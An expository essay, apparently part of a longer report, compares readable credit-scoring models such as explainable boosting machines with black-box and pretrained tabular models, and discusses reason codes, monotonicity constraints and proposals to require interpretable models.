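The main readable alternative to a large collection of trees is an additive model with a few interactions:

log odds = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_i is a curve that shows how one feature affects the score, and each f_ij is a surface for a pair of features. Developers leave out most pairs. The example credit model has this form, with D·U as its only pairwise term.

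*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how a popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves. It fits a small tree to the current prediction errors using only one feature, makes a small correction, and moves on to the next feature. After thousands of rounds, it adds up all the trees for each feature to get that feature's curve. It can then learn pairwise terms in a similar way.

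If there are no pairwise terms, reading off the reasons for a refusal is easy. A feature's contribution to the gap between the applicant and a reference person is

f_i(applicant's value) − f_i(reference's value)

An analyst finds two points on a curve and subtracts one from the other. This requires no sampling, and the result does not depend on the order of the features.

A formula made of curves and surfaces can still be hard to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces these models learn are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or valley and learns which two features each surface uses. In one example, a model with three surfaces predicts whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, a constant of −0.010 and contributions of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097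 add up to log odds of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of this total comes from one surface, so a reader knows which plot to examine.

In Koike's tests on six datasets, models with 15 such surfaces were about as accurate as additive models without interactions. On some of them, they were nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairwise terms. Simplifying the surfaces therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, but less than one might expect.

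### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Most comparisons use the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who has the outcome, such as default, than to a random person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Rudin's best evidence from lending is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted default as well as black boxes, and an additive model that Rudin helped to develop won one of the prizes. Schwartz and colleagues report a similar result for Lending Club loans. They used SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, to find the most important features in a boosted tree model, then trained readable models on ten of them, 88.5% fewer features than the original used. The readable models performed about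 as well as the original, so they could replace it.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* reports a larger test on health data. An explainable boosting machine, which can be read directly, had an AUC of 0.8430. Two boosted tree models had AUCs of 0.8430 and 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained model, had an AUC of 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

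Other evidence favours complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. That benchmark predates the explainable boosting machine, so it is weak evidence about the best readable models available now.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The best average results came from recent pretrained models, especially TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Developers pretrain these models on many artificial tables, and a lender then supplies its past loans as examples alongside the new applications. The advantage was largest when there were few loans or few defaults, which is when pretraining should help most. This may explain why TabICL gained only 0.001 on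 the much larger health dataset. A bank with millions of past loans therefore has less reason to use such a model than one launching a new product.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification problems, such as predicting default. If a lender tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate, another may still be accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to additive and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

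Readable models can also help people find and fix problems in the data, a benefit that benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

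Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist, based on the Rashomon effect. If many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This argument makes the third step plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for a particular problem or that anyone can find it.

The third step holds up well for large tabular datasets but is less certain for small ones. A lender can test it on its own data in either case.

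### Reasons from a readable formula

Choosing a readable model does not settle how to divide the interaction in Applicant A's score. The formula can even be written in two ways that give every applicant the same score:

f = −3 + 1.5D + 1.0U + 0.5Y + 1.0·D·U

f = −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y + 1.0·(D − 0.2)(U − 0.4)

The second version measures the interaction relative to the average applicant, which is a common convention for these models. Compared with someone who has no missed payment, low utilisation and an older file, A's score is higher by:

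| Part of the formula | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Utilisation | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The pair together | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A lender might list the pair as a separate reason rather than divide the interaction between its two features. In the first version, the pair would tie with utilisation for second place, but in the second version it would rank a distant third.

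The baseline Shapley values from earlier, 2.0 for the missed payment and 1.5 for utilisation, are the same for both versions. For a model with b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, Nair and colleagues show that the first feature gets

b₁(x₁ − r₁) + ½·b₁₂(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ + r₂)

where x is the applicant and r is the reference. The readable formula makes these values easy to calculate, but splitting the interaction equally is still a choice that the formula does not dictate.

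The choice of reference also matters, even for a purely additive scorecard. A rule for dividing a term's contribution among the features it involves is more important for Koike's model than for most, because nearly all of its terms may involve pairs of features.

The lender could also drop the interaction and use the additive formula −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y. With the old cutoff of −0.9, it would refuse an extra 3.6% of applicants, but with a cutoff of −0.5 it would refuse exactly the same people as the original. If the original formula gives the true risks, both have an AUC of 0.768, because their rankings differ only in how they order two groups with equal risk. The lender therefore doesn't need the interaction to decide whom to refuse. But the additive formula puts A's chance of default at about 50% instead of 62%, and this loss of accuracy would matter if the lender also used the model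 to set interest rates.

### Monotonicity and continuity

Some constraints make a model's behaviour easier to explain without making the whole model readable. For example, a monotonicity constraint can ensure that another late payment never lowers the predicted risk. If an applicant has more late payments than the reference, every difference that goes into the baseline Shapley value for late payments is zero or positive. The lender can then write "too many late payments" without checking whether they lowered the predicted risk.

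Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should satisfy such constraints wherever experts expect a relationship to go in one direction. To impose them on a neural network, they train it with a penalty for violations, check whether any remain, and increase the penalty until none do. The constrained network did slightly worse than an unconstrained one on the training data (an AUC of 0.807 against 0.810) but better on new customers (0.797 against 0.787). A likely reason is that the constraints stopped it from learning some of the noise. The test used only 5,000 simulated customers, from a simulation Nair and colleagues designed themselves, so real data might not show the same gain.

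FinRegLab says that when a relationship is U-shaped, such as the one between credit use and risk, developers sometimes constrain the main feature to follow the dominant trend and use another feature to capture the opposite trend. The notice can then give the correct direction of the effect in both cases.

The constrained network is still hard to read. It has three layers, with 35, 15 and 5 nodes, and Nair and colleagues needed Shapley values to explain its refusals. Yet Rudin's broad definition of interpretability includes models whose only constraint is that their output must rise with one of their inputs. A rule that required "interpretable" models would have to specify how much constraint is enough.

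Nair and colleagues also want the score to change continuously with inputs such as income or utilisation. In the example credit model, it does not. For someone with a missed payment and an older file, raising utilisation from 49% to 51% of the limit increases the score by 2.0, from −1.5 to 0.5. If U instead rose steadily from 0 at 30% utilisation to 1 at 70%, the same change would add only 0.1. Any cutoff creates a sharp boundary between approval and refusal, and this one would now be at 42%. But people just on either side of it would have nearly equal scores, and the lender could truthfully tell those it refused that the decision was close.

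Readability and continuity can conflict, because the categories that make a traditional scorecard easy to read also make its scores jump between one category and the next. The curves of an explainable boosting machine also have steps.

### Whether to require readable models

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a requirement that anyone deploying a black box prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This standard is probably too strict, because testing can show that particular interpretable models are worse, but someone might later find a better one.

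Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin accepts that they can require difficult computation and expertise that many organisations lack, but argues that the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model in high-stakes decisions. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Rudin also argues that complicated systems lead to more mistakes. The COMPAS reoffending score needs more than 130 inputs. If people have a 1% chance of entering each one incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. But a readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem, so this is an argument for using few inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner did not keep it secret.

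The best argument for complex models is that they may help people whom simple models score inaccurately. FinRegLab cites an estimate that in 2020 about 12.5% of US adults had too little credit history for the most common credit scores. A more accurate model could identify those who would repay, and they may benefit more from a loan than from a clearer explanation of a refusal. Complex models also find patterns that developers would miss. For example, a missed payment may matter less on a card that its owner rarely uses. The lender can test explanations of a complex model by changing the inputs and rerunning it.

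This is a good reason to use a complex model if the gain in accuracy is real, but lenders should measure the gain against the best readable model, not just a plain logistic regression. An additive model with pairwise terms could also learn the pattern about rarely used cards, because that pattern involves only two features.

FinRegLab adds that familiar regressions are less transparent than they look. Developers with four overlapping measures of an applicant's card limits might keep two without recording why they dropped the others or when the dropped measures would have predicted better. The final formula shows the weights but not these choices.

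Most lenders in FinRegLab's account combine constraints on a model with explanation tools. They may limit the depth of trees or the number of layers in a network, restrict how many inputs can interact, or require linear and monotonic relationships with a few well-supported exceptions. They then use tools such as Shapley values and plots to check what the model has learned. Some set strict limits as a matter of policy, while others test how much each constraint reduces accuracy. Even models that lenders call "inherently interpretable" can involve complex mathematics and need careful validation.

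Some banks use a complex model only to review applicants whom their traditional model has rejected. The complex model can approve more people but cannot reject anyone the traditional model would accept. When both models reject an applicant, lenders disagree about which one the notice should explain. Many use the traditional model's reasons, while others argue for the complex model's because it determined the outcome.

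Rudin's weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. This seems more workable than a ban, and banks already do much of the testing it would require. FinRegLab says that bank reviewers often compare a proposed model with simpler ones, and that developers generally propose the more complex model only if it predicts better. Banks differ on how large the improvement must be. If they published the comparisons, regulators and applicants could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth losing a formula they could read.
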